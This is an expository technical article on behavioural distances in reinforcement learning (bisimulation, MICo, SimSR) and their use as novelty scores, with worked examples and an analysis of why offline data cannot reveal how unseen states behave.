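# Learning a behavioural distance and judging novelty from the same limited data

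## What is a behavioural distance, and how does it become a novelty score?

A behavioural distance measures how much two states of an environment differ in the rewards and later states they lead to. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to act from numerical rewards. Echchahed and Castro (2025), in *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a self-driving car. Buildings may fill half the camera image, but their colour doesn't affect how the car should drive, while a traffic light that takes up a few pixels matters a great deal. The behavioural distance between two camera images should therefore be small when only the buildings differ and large when the traffic light differs.

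Researchers first wanted behavioural distances so they could merge equivalent states and shrink large problems. Later, they also used them to judge novelty. An agent treats a state as unfamiliar when it is far from everything in the agent's recorded experience.

### Environments, policies and recorded data

The usual mathematical model of an environment is the Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in some state, the agent picks an action, and the environment produces a reward (a number) and a next state. The next state may be random, but its probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A transition is the record of one step, consisting of the state, action, reward and next state.

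A policy, π, is a rule for picking actions. To compare policies one needs a way of adding up rewards over time, and the convention is to let later rewards count for less. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now is worth about 0.35 today. The value of a state $s$ under π is the expected discounted total from there on, and it satisfies a recursion, the Bellman equation:

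$$V^\pi(s) = r_s + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[V^\pi(s')]$$

Here $r_s$ is the average reward that π earns in $s$, and $s'$ is the next state. The value of a state is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The optimal value, $V^*(s)$, is the highest that any policy can reach.

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns only from a fixed dataset $D$ of transitions, without trying actions itself. An earlier behaviour policy, often unknown, produced these transitions. The states or state-action pairs that $D$ covers are its support. Dadashi, Rezaeifar and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pseudometric Learning*, point out that such datasets typically lack many of the possible states, and many of the possible actions in the states they do contain. The agent will eventually meet a state outside the support, and it helps to know how far that state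 is from the support.

### The bisimulation metric

Before there was a distance there was a yes-or-no relation, bisimulation, which came from the theory of concurrent processes. Two states are bisimilar if every action earns the same immediate reward in both and leads, with the same probabilities, to states that are themselves bisimilar. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a paper first presented in 2004, objected that this is too brittle to use. Transition probabilities mostly come from experiments or estimates, and a tiny error in one of them is enough to make equivalent states look different. They proposed a distance instead, the bisimulation metric. Leaving out the weights that their version puts on the two terms, it is the solution of

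$$d(s_i,s_j) = \max_a \big(|r(s_i,a) - r(s_j,a)| + \gamma\, W_d(P(s_i,a), P(s_j,a))\big)$$

The first term is the difference in immediate reward when the agent takes action $a$ in both states. The second is the discounted distance between the two distributions over next states, measured by $W_d$, the Wasserstein or Kantorovich distance. $W_d$ is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other, where the distance from state $x$ to state $y$ is $d(x,y)$. The maximum selects the action that separates the two states most.

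The distance $d$ appears on both sides of the equation, but it can be found by iteration. The first round sets $d = 0$ everywhere and computes the right-hand side for every pair of states. Each later round does the same with the distances from the round before, and the values converge to a single solution. *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes* (Tao, Xu and You, 2025) bounds the error left after $n$ rounds by $\gamma^n \bar{R}/(1-\gamma)$, where $\bar{R}$ is the largest reward gap between any two states.

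The metric is useful because it bounds the difference in optimal value between two states: $|V^*(s_i) - V^*(s_j)| \le d(s_i,s_j)$. States that are close in the metric therefore have similar optimal values. Strictly speaking, it is a pseudometric, because it is designed to assign distance zero to different states that are bisimilar.

The maximum over actions has a cost, though. It brings in actions that no sensible agent would take, and it compares actions by their labels. Castro (2019), in *Scalable methods for computing state similarity in deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, gives a small case at γ = 0.9 in which two states have the same optimal value, 10K for a reward of size K, and yet lie 10K apart, because the good action carries the label a in one state and b in the other. Castro's remedy is to fix a policy π and compare only what happens under it:

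$$d^\pi(s_i,s_j) = |r_i - r_j| + \gamma\, W_{d^\pi}(P_i, P_j)$$

Now $r_i$ is the average reward that π earns in $s_i$, and $P_i$ is the distribution over next states when the agent follows π. The definition no longer takes a maximum, and $d^\pi$ bounds the difference in $V^\pi$, the value under that one policy. If the environment and the policy are both deterministic, each state has a single successor, so there is no transport problem to solve. The distance is then the reward gap plus γ times the distance between the two successors.

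### A distance worked out by hand

Ferns and colleagues illustrate their metric with an environment of four states and one action, and a version with specific numbers can be solved by hand. State M (a mine) gives a reward of 1 at every step, and state E (empty) gives 0. Once the agent is in either state, it stays there. States A and B also give 0. From A, the agent moves to M with probability 0.1 and to E with probability 0.9, while from B the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.6. The discount factor γ is 0.9. With only one action there is only one policy, so the original metric and the fixed-policy version are the same.

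Begin with E and M. Each leads back to itself, so the equation reads $d(E,M) = 1 + 0.9\,d(E,M)$, which gives 10.

Neither A nor B gives a reward, so the reward term is zero. Turning A's distribution over next states into B's means moving 0.3 of probability from E to M, at a cost of 10 per unit, so the transport cost is 3. After discounting, $d(A,B) = 0.9 \times 3 = 2.7$.

This distance matches the difference in value between A and B. M has a value of 10, A has 0.9 and B has 3.6, so A and B differ by 2.7. In general, the distance can be larger than the difference in value. Suppose one state gives a reward of 1 now and nothing afterwards, while another gives nothing now and 1/0.9 on the next step. Both have a value of 1, but the distance between them is 2, because their rewards differ at both steps and the differences do not cancel. A behavioural distance therefore contains more information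 than a comparison of values.

The same environment shows what a distance adds to a relation. Let the reward at M be only 0.01, and let the probability of reaching M be 0.10 from A and 0.11 from B. A and B are still not bisimilar, but the distance between them is only 0.0009.

### Sampled next states and the pair process

Computing the exact bisimulation metric takes a lot of computation because it involves solving a transport problem for every pair of states. *MICo* (Castro, Kastner and colleagues, 2021) reports that the time needed in practice grows roughly as the fifth power of the number of states, times the number of actions. The exact metric also requires the transition probabilities, which an agent seldom has. Instead, the agent has samples of next states, and estimates of the metric from such samples are generally biased.

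MICo, short for "matching under independent couplings", gives up the search for the cheapest transport plan. Draw a next state from each of the two distributions, independently, and take the average distance between the draws:

$$U(s_i,s_j) = |r_i - r_j| + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[U(s_i',s_j')]$$

The MICo recursion has the same form as the Bellman equation above. Castro and colleagues prove that it is an ordinary value-function equation in a "lifted" process, whose states are pairs of states from the original environment. One can picture two copies of the agent running independently. The lifted process's reward at each step is the gap between the two copies' rewards, and $U(s_i,s_j)$ is the expected discounted sum of these gaps when one copy starts in $s_i$ and the other in $s_j$.

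In the four-state environment, suppose one copy starts in A and the other in B, and they move independently. They end up in different states with probability 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.42. From then on the gap is 1 at every step, which gives a discounted total of 10 measured from arrival, or 9 measured from the start. So $U(A,B) = 0.42 \times 9 = 3.78$. The exact metric gives only 2.7 because it uses the optimal coupling, which keeps the two copies together as often as the probabilities allow, so they separate only 30% of the time.

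Because the lifted process is a normal Markov decision process, standard methods for estimating values can also estimate distances. Given a transition from each of two states, one moves the estimate of $U(s_i,s_j)$ slightly towards $|r_i - r_j| + \gamma U(s_i',s_j')$. Castro and colleagues prove that this converges to the true $U$ if rewards depend only on the state, the step sizes shrink suitably and every pair comes up infinitely often. The last condition is demanding because a dataset that visits half of the states supplies at most a quarter of the pairs.

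Because the draws are independent, two copies that both start in B still move to different states 48% of the time, so $U(B,B) = 4.32$. By this measure B is further from itself than from A. A state has zero self-distance only if everything that follows from it under the policy is deterministic. A measure of this kind is called a diffuse metric. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (Abichandani, Chong and colleagues, 2026) replaces the reward gap with a score for whether two actions of a language-model agent contradict each other, and treats the self-distance as a measure of how inconsistently the agent behaves from one run to the next.

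For comparing states the self-distances are a nuisance, and Castro and colleagues subtract half of each state's own to get a reduced distance, $U(s_i,s_j) - \tfrac12 U(s_i,s_i) - \tfrac12 U(s_j,s_j)$. The four-state environment then gives:

| Pair | Difference in value | Bisimulation metric | MICo | Reduced MICo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E and M | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| A and B | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.78 | 0.81 |
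| B and E | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 1.44 |
| B and B | 0 | 0 | 4.32 | 0 |

The reduced distance between A and B is smaller than their difference in value, so the guarantee no longer holds. Castro and colleagues prove with a two-state example that this can happen. They also computed both quantities in randomly generated environments, where the reduced distance was still larger on average.

### Training an encoder on pairs

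When states are camera images, the agent may never see the same image twice, so a table of behavioural distances doesn't work. Researchers instead train an encoder, a neural network φ that maps each state to a vector, so that a simple distance between vectors approximates the behavioural distance.

MICo computes its distance from the lengths of the two vectors and the angle between them, and the lengths represent the self-distances. Zang, Li and Wang (2021), in *SimSR*, use only the cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine of the angle. This treats every vector as having length one and puts every state at distance zero from itself. They wanted to avoid feature collapse, in which the encoder maps different inputs to nearly the same vector, and they argue that MICo's non-zero self-distances make it more likely. The recursion is otherwise the same as MICo's. It uses sampled pairs of next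 states, which come either directly from the recorded transitions or from a learned model of the dynamics.

SimSR states that its recursion has the same solution as MICo's. That can only be approximately right when chance is involved, because the recursion requires a positive distance between B and itself, while the cosine distance between them is always zero. The cosine distance also never exceeds 2, so it cannot equal a distance like the 10 between E and M unless one first scales the rewards down.

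Training goes the same way in both methods. Draw a batch of transitions from the store and pair them up; a batch of 256 gives 32,640 different pairs. For each pair, compute a target: the absolute difference of the two recorded rewards, plus γ times the current distance between the two recorded next states. A slowly changing copy of the encoder supplies that second part, so that the target doesn't shift with every update. Then adjust φ to bring the distance between the two present states closer to the target. Written as a loss, with $\bar\phi$ for the slow copy and $g$ for the distance between vectors, this is

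$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(g(\phi(s_i),\phi(s_j)) - |r_i - r_j| - \gamma\, g(\bar\phi(s_i'),\bar\phi(s_j'))\big)^2\Big]$$

In the original experiments, the store was a replay buffer, which holds the agent's own past steps and grows as it acts. Offline, the store is the fixed dataset $D$. *Understanding and Addressing the Pitfalls of Bisimulation-based Representations in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zang, Li and colleagues, 2023) treats the offline case as learning the fixed-policy distance for the behaviour policy before training a new policy.

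### From distance to novelty score

Once there is a distance between states, a novelty score takes one more line. It is the distance from a state to its nearest neighbour in the dataset:

$$n(s) = \min_{x \in D} d(s,x)$$

Suppose $D$ contains A and E but not B or M. Under the exact metric, A is the nearest neighbour of both B and M, so B scores 2.7 and M scores 9.1. An agent with a threshold of 5 would treat B as familiar and M as new.

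With an exact fixed-policy metric, $n(s) = 2.7$ means that some state on record has a value within 2.7 of the value of $s$ under that policy, so the score is in units of reward. Unreduced MICo distances can give a positive score even to a state on record. If $D$ contained both B and E, B would score 3.6, its distance to E. In practice, the agent also has to learn $d$ from the same $D$, so the score is least reliable for the unfamiliar states it is meant to find.

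A score like this can be used to discourage novelty or to encourage it. Dadashi and colleagues want to keep an offline agent near known data, because its value estimate for an action absent from the data can be far too high and it collects no new experience to correct the error. Their algorithm, PLOFF, applies the nearest-neighbour distance to state-action pairs and rewards the policy for keeping that distance small. An agent that is free to explore can instead seek out high scores, and Tao and colleagues count exploration among the established uses of bisimulation metrics.

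A third possibility is to ask for help when a state is unfamiliar. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent in an environment where some mistakes are permanent and a mentor demonstrates what to do when asked. At each step, an underlying learning algorithm proposes an action. The agent then finds the nearest earlier state in which it asked because of unfamiliarity and the mentor chose that same action. If that state is further away than a threshold ε, the agent asks again and copies the mentor; otherwise it takes the proposed action. Under standard learning assumptions, both the rate of requests and the average shortfall against the mentor go to zero as the time horizon grows.

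That result depends on an assumption Plaut and colleagues call local generalisation. It says that using the mentor's action from state $s'$ in state $s$ reduces the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most a constant times the distance between $s$ and $s'$. Whether this holds depends on how distance is measured. In their example of a spot on an X-ray, if the risk of cancer jumped at 3 mm, spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm would be close in size but very different in risk, and the assumption would fail for an encoding that records size as a plain number. The agent only needs a way to find the distance to the nearest earlier state, not the right encoding itself. A behavioural distance is a natural candidate, though Plaut and colleagues don't propose a particular distance.

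### Why leave out irrelevant detail?

Using the distance between raw images as a novelty score causes two kinds of error. New wallpaper in a familiar room changes thousands of pixels and produces a false alarm, which is a high score for a state that behaves like states in the data. A small object on the floor changes a few pixels and may produce false familiarity, which is a low score for a state whose consequences differ from everything in the data. Dadashi and colleagues note that Euclidean distance is a poor measure of similarity for images, but works well in some control tasks where the state is a short list of physical measurements.

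Castro illustrates the ideal behavioural distance with a grid world and an exact copy of it. At every move, the agent has a 50% chance of jumping to the matching position in the other grid. The copy doubles the number of states without changing the task. The bisimulation metric assigns a distance of zero between each cell and its copy, so an agent with data from only one grid would find nothing new in the other.

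Irrelevant detail in the state encoding can also lead to more requests for help. Plaut and colleagues' upper bound on these requests contains the term $(\text{diameter}/\varepsilon)^n$, where the diameter is the largest distance between any two states the agent visits, $\varepsilon$ is the threshold, and $n$ is the number of dimensions in the encoding. If the diameter is 100 times the threshold, each extra dimension multiplies this term by 100, even if it is irrelevant to the task. An encoder that drops the irrelevant dimensions would save the mentor a great deal of time.

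It is less clear how much of this holds for the approximations. In *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025) prove that the original bisimulation metric gives distance zero to two observations that differ only in task-irrelevant noise. The fixed-policy version does so if the policy does not depend on the noise. MICo generally does not, unless both the policy and the environment are deterministic. Luo, Ni and colleagues also trained encoders in noisy control tasks and isolated the effect of the distance loss, which contributed only marginally to filtering out the noise.

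"Irrelevant" here means only that something makes no difference to present or future reward, and the reward function may be incomplete. For example, a warehouse robot might be rewarded for the number of boxes it moves, with no penalty for passing close to people. If a person standing nearby never affects the number of boxes moved, an aisle with someone in it and an empty aisle are at distance zero. Even the exact metric, computed with full knowledge of the environment, would give the occupied aisle a novelty score of zero if the empty one was in the data.

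## Why can the data not say whether an unseen state behaves differently?

In the warehouse example, the occupied aisle scored zero because the reward took no account of people, and more data would not have changed that. A novelty score can also be wrong because the dataset has no record of what happens after the state in question. Let X be a state from which no recorded transition starts. The difficulty then arises in five steps:

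1. The novelty score of X is the behavioural distance from X to the nearest recorded state.
2. That distance depends on the rewards and later states that follow X.
3. The dataset contains no transition out of X, so it contains neither.
4. The encoder still maps X to a vector, and the vector still gives a distance. Its size depends on how the network extends to X what it learned at other states.
5. The agent uses the score to decide whether it can trust what it learned at other states.

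The check in step 5 therefore relies on the extrapolation it is supposed to check. If the network wrongly treats X like a recorded state, that error will make the novelty score low and is also likely to make the agent act wrongly in X. *Removable Defects* (2026) studies an actor and a detector that share one restriction, and argues that even the best decision rule cannot make up for it, because the rule never receives the information it needs. For the same reason, moving the threshold on the novelty score would not help. Dadashi and colleagues, whose PLOFF algorithm uses a score of this kind, acknowledge that their learned distance may conflate different state-action pairs when the data cover very little of the environment.

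### Two worlds with the same data

An example shows how large the error can be. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, every recorded state earns 0 forever, and state X is not in the data. Two possible worlds differ only in the reward at X. In both, X leads back to itself, but it earns 0 at every step in world 1 and 1 at every step in world 2. With γ = 0.9, the true novelty score of X is 0 in world 1 and 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 in world 2.

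The behaviour policy never reached X, so both worlds produce the same dataset. X also looks the same in both. A learning algorithm has nothing else to work from, so it must output the same score, $q$, in both worlds. Its error is $|q|$ in world 1 and $|10 - q|$ in world 2. These errors add up to at least 10, so the larger one is at least 5. Choosing $q = 5$ achieves this minimum, with an error of 5 in both worlds.

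Randomness in training makes no difference, because the scores then have the same distribution in both worlds and the average errors still add up to at least 10. More data from the same states doesn't help either. If rewards span a range $R$, the largest possible distance is $R/(1-\gamma)$, and the error that no algorithm can avoid in both worlds is half of that:

$$\frac{R}{2(1-\gamma)}$$

For $R = 1$, this is 5 at γ = 0.9 and 50 at γ = 0.99.

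The bound is this large because all the recorded states earn the lowest reward. Suppose the dataset also contained a state that earns 1 at every step. The distances from X to the two kinds of recorded state would always add up to 10, so the nearer one would be at most 5 away. X would have a score of 5 if it earned 0.5 at every step and a score of 0 if it earned nothing, so any fixed score would be wrong by at least 2.5 in one of these cases. More varied data would therefore reduce the unavoidable error in this example but not remove it.

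Statisticians have long used pairs of worlds like this. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) traces the method to a 1965 paper by Huber and applies it to detectors that adapt without labels. It concludes that any such detector needs some assumption that separates the two worlds. *Learning to Test* (2026) proves a version for alarms, in which two systems behave identically wherever there are data, but only one is sound in the conditions where it will be used. A test that raises a false alarm for the sound system at most 5% of the time also detects the faulty one at most 5% of the time, which is no better than an alarm that goes off at random.

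The same argument appears in offline reinforcement learning. *Offline Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning with Adaptively Collected Data* (2023) compares two versions of a small environment, one with no rewards and one with a reward of 1 for going right at the second step. The program that collects the data starts by going left, and with probability one half it goes left in every later episode too. In that case both versions produce the same dataset, although a policy that always goes right has value 0 in the first and 1 in the second.

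The argument does not require identical datasets. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves a lower bound for two families of environments by showing that the datasets they produce have similar distributions. The same reasoning applies to X if the behaviour policy reaches it only rarely. If the policy reaches X in 1% of episodes and the dataset holds 50 episodes, the chance that X is missing is about 60%. The average error over possible datasets is then at least 3 in one of the two worlds.

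All these bounds apply to the worse of the two worlds. If 99% of unseen states behaved like recorded ones, and the rest like X in world 2, a score of 0 would usually be right and its average error would be only 0.1. But the 99% is an assumption about unseen states, and we can't confirm it from the dataset.

### Three reasons for a distance near zero

A learned distance between two states may be near zero for reasons other than missing data. The states may really be equivalent, like a room before and after its wallpaper is changed. The definition of the distance may also ignore a real difference, in which case the distance would be zero even if every transition were recorded.

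*Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the definition is at fault. In state $s_1$ the policy picks one of two actions with equal probability. One earns 0 and stays in $s_1$, while the other earns 1 and moves to $s_3$. Each step in $s_3$ earns ½ and stays in $s_3$. State $s_2$ is like $s_1$, except that the action earning 1 has a different label.

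The fixed-policy bisimulation metric compares average rewards. The average is ½ at every step from all three states, so the distance between any two of them is zero. An agent with data only from $s_3$ would therefore not judge $s_1$ to be novel, even if it knew the environment fully. Yet the two states differ a great deal under other policies. At γ = 0.9, a policy that always takes the action that earns 0 in $s_1$ gets a discounted total of 0 from $s_1$ and 5 from $s_3$.

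Zhang and colleagues propose comparing individual rewards instead of averages, replacing $|\mathbb{E}[r_i] - \mathbb{E}[r_j]|$ with $\mathbb{E}|r_i - r_j|$. This puts a positive distance between $s_1$ and $s_3$. The change is less convincing for $s_1$ and $s_2$, the pair they use to motivate it, because two independent runs from $s_1$ can also earn different rewards. Under the new equations, $s_1$ is exactly as far from itself as from $s_2$. MICo, which compares average rewards, would put $s_1$ at distance zero from itself in this example.

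A fixed-policy distance is also unaffected by actions the policy never takes. Suppose one of two otherwise identical rooms has a trapdoor that opens when someone pulls a lever. If the behaviour policy never pulls levers, the distance between the rooms is zero, however much data that policy collects.

| Reason for the near-zero distance | Example | Distance with complete data |
|---|---|---|
| The states are equivalent | A room with new wallpaper | Stays at 0, correctly |
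| The definition ignores the difference | $s_1$ and $s_3$ | Stays at 0 |
| The dataset lacks the transitions | X in world 2 | Rises to 10 |

An agent that can collect transitions from X can find out whether the distance was zero because data were missing. If the distance stays at zero after that, someone still has to judge whether the definition leaves out anything that matters. An offline agent can neither run this test nor make this judgement. Missing transitions can also make distances between states in the dataset inaccurate, and Zang and colleagues prove that this can happen even when the training loss is zero.

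### Absent from the data, or different in behaviour?

An agent could avoid false familiarity in the two-world example by giving every unseen state a score of 10. This would be right in world 2 and a false alarm in world 1. The rule depends only on whether X is in the data, so it requires no prediction of what X does. Checking whether X is in the data need not be circular, because the recorded states are the evidence. With a finite list of states, the agent can check by looking X up.

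Camera images and physical measurements rarely repeat exactly, so a detector needs a rule for how far the familiar region extends around the recorded states. Machine-learning researchers study this as out-of-distribution detection, in which a learner trained on samples from one distribution must later flag inputs from another it has never seen. Fang, Li and colleagues asked when this is possible in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024, extending a 2022 conference paper). They call the problem learnable if a single algorithm's error approaches the best achievable error as the sample grows, at a rate that holds for every pair of distributions under consideration.

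If familiar and new inputs can come from any pair of distributions, the problem isn't learnable, because the two may overlap. Fang and colleagues prove that even without overlap, under mild conditions, the problem remains unlearnable for any class of detectors with a finite VC dimension, a standard measure of how many patterns a class of rules can fit. In ordinary classification, a finite VC dimension normally guarantees learnability. When the number of possible inputs is finite and the familiar data form a single class, the problem is learnable, under similar conditions, only if the class of detectors contains practically every possible rule. They conclude that we should not expect one detector to work everywhere.

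Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, showed that ruling out overlap is not enough to make detection learnable, even with no limit on the class of detectors. When half of the test inputs are new, no detector can guarantee an expected error rate below a quarter. They also disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues about when detection is learnable, using a class of rules, each of which accepts every number between 0 and 1 except a single number. This class has a VC dimension of 1, but a finite sample of accepted numbers leaves infinitely many candidates for the exception.

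The better news depends on a weaker kind of learnability, in which the necessary sample size may depend on the unknown distributions. The learner keeps drawing samples until it has enough, and no one can say in advance how many that will be. Garov and Chaudhuri show what various assumptions then achieve:

| Assumption about familiar and new inputs | Is detection learnable? |
|---|---|
| They do not overlap | No |
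| They are more than a known distance τ apart | Yes, and with a sample size fixed in advance if the familiar region has a known maximum diameter |
| They do not overlap, and the density of one of them has a known limit on how abruptly it changes | Yes, on the same terms |
| They do not overlap, and the familiar region is convex | No, in two or more dimensions |
| They do not overlap, the familiar region is convex, and the familiar inputs have a density | Yes, but in two or more dimensions no sample size fixed in advance is enough |

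When every novel input is more than τ from every familiar one, a simple detector works. It accepts any input within τ of a training sample and flags the rest. It never accepts a novel input, and with enough samples it accepts nearly all familiar ones. It uses no rewards or later states. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may work well in practice because real data have helpful properties of this kind.

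These results are consistent with the two-world argument. X is absent from the data in both worlds, so a perfect detector of absence correctly flags it in both. But it can't determine whether X matters. It would flag both new wallpaper and a new hazard, and behavioural distances were meant to prevent false alarms like the wallpaper.

The detector also needs a distance that puts familiar and new inputs more than τ apart, which distance between raw images may not do. Using the learned behavioural distance instead brings back the circularity, because whether X falls inside a ball then depends on where the encoder places X.

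A score that is a single number can also miss a change in the inputs. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) builds on a 2021 result that, for almost any such score, some different distribution of inputs produces exactly the same distribution of scores. Suppose the only recorded state is the middle of a corridor and the score is the distance from it. If an agent that used to wander equally to both sides started going only to the right, the distribution of scores could stay the same.

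### Which assumptions escape the argument, and at what cost?

To infer anything about X beyond its absence from the data, a learner needs an assumption that rules out one of the two worlds. The literature contains several such assumptions, and each has a drawback.

*Stable Offline Value Function Learning with Bisimulation-based Representations* (Pavse, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves that behavioural representations can stabilise offline value estimates. The proofs assume that, in every state, each action the evaluated policy might take has some chance of appearing in the dataset. The convergence proof of Dadashi and colleagues requires even more, namely a finite, deterministic environment in which every combination of two state-action pairs is sampled with at least some fixed probability. With coverage like this and enough data, X would be in the dataset. The assumption therefore makes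 the distances trustworthy by ruling out the unseen states that a novelty score is meant to find.

**Smoothness in a metric chosen beforehand.** Here the learner assumes that states which are close in some independent metric have similar values. The local generalisation that Plaut and colleagues assume for their help-seeking agent is similar in spirit. Tang, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *Off-Policy Interval Estimation with Lipschitz Value Iteration*, assume that the value of a state-action pair changes by at most η per unit of distance. In a deterministic environment, they compute the highest and lowest values of a policy that are consistent with this limit and with the recorded transitions. The gap between the two is at most

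$$\frac{2\eta\rho}{1-\gamma}$$

where ρ is the largest distance from any state-action pair to its nearest recorded neighbour.

Suppose X lies at distance 1 from a recorded state and η = 2. The recorded state has a value of 0, so X can have a value of at most 2, which rules out world 2. In this example, the novelty score of X equals its value because the recorded states give zero reward and no reward is negative. The score is therefore between 0 and 2, so a guess of 1 is wrong by at most 1.

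This precision can take a lot of data. In a space with $k$ dimensions, halving ρ takes about $2^k$ times as many samples, or 1,024 times as many when $k = 10$. More seriously, η can't be determined from the data. Tang and colleagues point out that one can always add a small, steep change to a value function without affecting its fit to the data. They suggest estimating η from the steepest changes in reward and next state in the data, and raising it if the upper bound ever falls below the lower one.

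This procedure fails in the two-world example. Every recorded reward is 0, so the steepest change in reward is 0 and so is the estimate of η. Both bounds on the value of X are then 0, and they never cross. The procedure would give X a value of exactly 0, which is wrong in world 2. Its check can detect when η is too small for the recorded states, but not when it is too small for X.

Under the exact bisimulation metric, a behavioural distance, values never change by more than 1 per unit of distance, so η = 1 is always safe. But the learner has only an estimate of this metric, and the guarantee does not extend to estimates.

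Even when the model class is restricted to a few value functions, the recorded states may not determine which one is right. *A Variant of the Wang-Foster-Kakade Lower Bound for the Discounted Setting* (Amortila, Jiang and Xie, 2020) shows this with a two-state environment. State $s_A$ earns 0 and leads to $s_B$, which earns $r$ at every step and leads back to itself. The dataset contains only the step from $s_A$ to $s_B$. Each state has a single feature $\phi(s)$, which is γ for $s_A$ and 1 for $s_B$, and the learner knows that value is proportional to this feature, $V(s) = \theta\,\phi(s)$.

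That assumption is true and very restrictive, since it leaves only one unknown number, θ. But the recorded step cannot determine θ. Its Bellman equation is $V(s_A) = 0 + \gamma V(s_B)$, and substituting the features gives $\gamma\theta = \gamma\theta$, which holds for every θ. Even infinitely many copies of the step would not help to estimate $r$. The construction simplifies one in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* (2020), where the number of samples needed is finite but grows exponentially with the length of the task.

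The value of the recorded state $s_A$ is also uncertain. If γ = 0.9 and $r$ is either 0 or 1, then $s_A$ is worth either 0 or 9.

A model class helps only if it links what happens in unseen states to the recorded data. Suppose the learner assumed that reward, too, is proportional to the feature. It would then conclude from the recorded reward of 0 at $s_A$ that the reward at $s_B$ is also 0. This conclusion is wrong whenever $r$ is not 0, but nothing in the dataset contradicts it.

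## What does the trained network do away from its training data?

The distance a trained network gives for the unseen state X depends on the network's architecture, its starting weights and how training on other states changed those weights.

### An unseen state on its way through the network

*Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction* (Zhang, McAllister and colleagues, 2020) introduced Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC), which several later systems build on. Its encoder turns each state into a vector, and a second network, the latent dynamics head, predicts the next vector from the current vector and the action. The distance between two states is the sum of the absolute differences between the coordinates of their vectors. DBC uses the recorded rewards directly, while *DeepMDP* (Gelada, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) adds a reward head that predicts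 the reward from the vector and the action.

In a system with all four parts, training constrains each part only where there are records:

| Part | What constrains it on the data | What is missing at X |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | For each pair of recorded states, the reward gap plus the discounted distance between predicted next vectors | X is in no pair |
| Reward head | The recorded reward | No recorded reward |
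| Latent dynamics head | The encoder's vector for the recorded next state | No recorded next state |
| Distance formula | Nothing, since it has no weights of its own | It is only as good as the vectors |

X may still appear in the data as the last state of a recorded run. DBC then uses X's vector as a target for the state before it, but blocks updates through targets, so no loss term corrects X's vector.

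A small example shows how much this leaves open. A robot stands at position $u$ in a corridor, between 0 and 1, and earns $u$ at every step without moving. With γ = 0.9, the true distance between two positions is 10 times the gap between them. The dataset covers the whole corridor, but a warning light $v$ is off ($v = 0$) throughout. Let the encoder output a single number:

$$\phi = w_u u + w_v v$$

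Training can bring $w_u$ to 10, which makes every recorded distance right. Every update to $w_v$ contains the factor $v$, which is 0, so $w_v$ keeps its starting value.

Let X be the middle of the corridor with the light on, where the robot loses 1 at every step. The nearest recorded state is $u = 0$, so the true novelty score is 10. If $w_v$ started at 0.1, the encoder maps X to 5.1, the same number as position 0.51, so X gets a score of 0. If $w_v$ started at 8, the encoder maps X to 13, which is 3 away from the nearest recorded state. But the network would also give a score of 3 if the light were harmless, which would be a false alarm.

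The two heads can't be used to detect the error, because they take only the encoder's output as input. On the data, a reward head that predicts $\phi/10$ and a dynamics head that predicts no change are both exactly right. With $w_v = 0.1$, they predict the same reward and the same next vector for X as for position 0.51. One step of the recursion from these predictions therefore gives a distance of 0 between the two states, which matches the encoder's distance.

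In a deep network, each weight contributes to many features, so training on familiar inputs also changes the output for unfamiliar ones. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) studied these outputs in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, training image and text models on eight datasets and testing them on increasingly unfamiliar inputs. The predictions drifted towards a constant, usually close to the best guess possible without seeing the input. For a network that minimises squared error, that guess is the average training label. Unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals in the later layers, so the output came mostly from the network's fixed bias terms. The pattern had exceptions, such as adversarial inputs, which are altered to mislead the network.

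If reward and dynamics heads drift in this way, they will predict roughly the average reward and the average next vector for X, and X will look like an ordinary state. In the two-world example, where every recorded reward is 0, the reward head would predict 0 for X, which is wrong in world 2. The encoder's output might also drift towards a constant vector. The score of X would then depend on whether any recorded states lie near that vector, and very different unseen states would look alike. All this is inference, because Kang and colleagues did not test encoders trained on behavioural distances.

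The drift is also only a tendency, and single inputs can depart from it. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) found in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* that classifiers trained on the same data could range from very confident to very uncertain on the same unfamiliar input.

### Small on average, or small everywhere?

A training loss is an average over the data, so it can be small even when the error at some states is large. If a model is exact at 999 of 1,000 equally common states and off by 1 at the last, its average error is 0.001 and its worst error is 1. If that last state is missing from the data, the training loss doesn't include the error there at all.

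Gelada and colleagues worked out what each kind of loss can guarantee. Let $L_R$ be the error of the reward head and $L_P$ the error of the latent dynamics head. Let $K$ limit how much the model's value function changes per unit of distance between vectors. If "max" marks the largest error over all states and actions, then

$$|Q(s_1,a) - Q(s_2,a)| \le K\,d(\phi(s_1),\phi(s_2)) + \frac{2\,(L_R^{\max} + \gamma K L_P^{\max})}{1-\gamma}$$

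where $Q(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in $s$ and following the policy afterwards. If both errors are zero everywhere, two states with different values can't share a vector. This would rule out the worst kind of false familiarity. But Gelada and colleagues point out that in large tasks one can't even measure these maxima, let alone minimise them, because data from many regions are missing.

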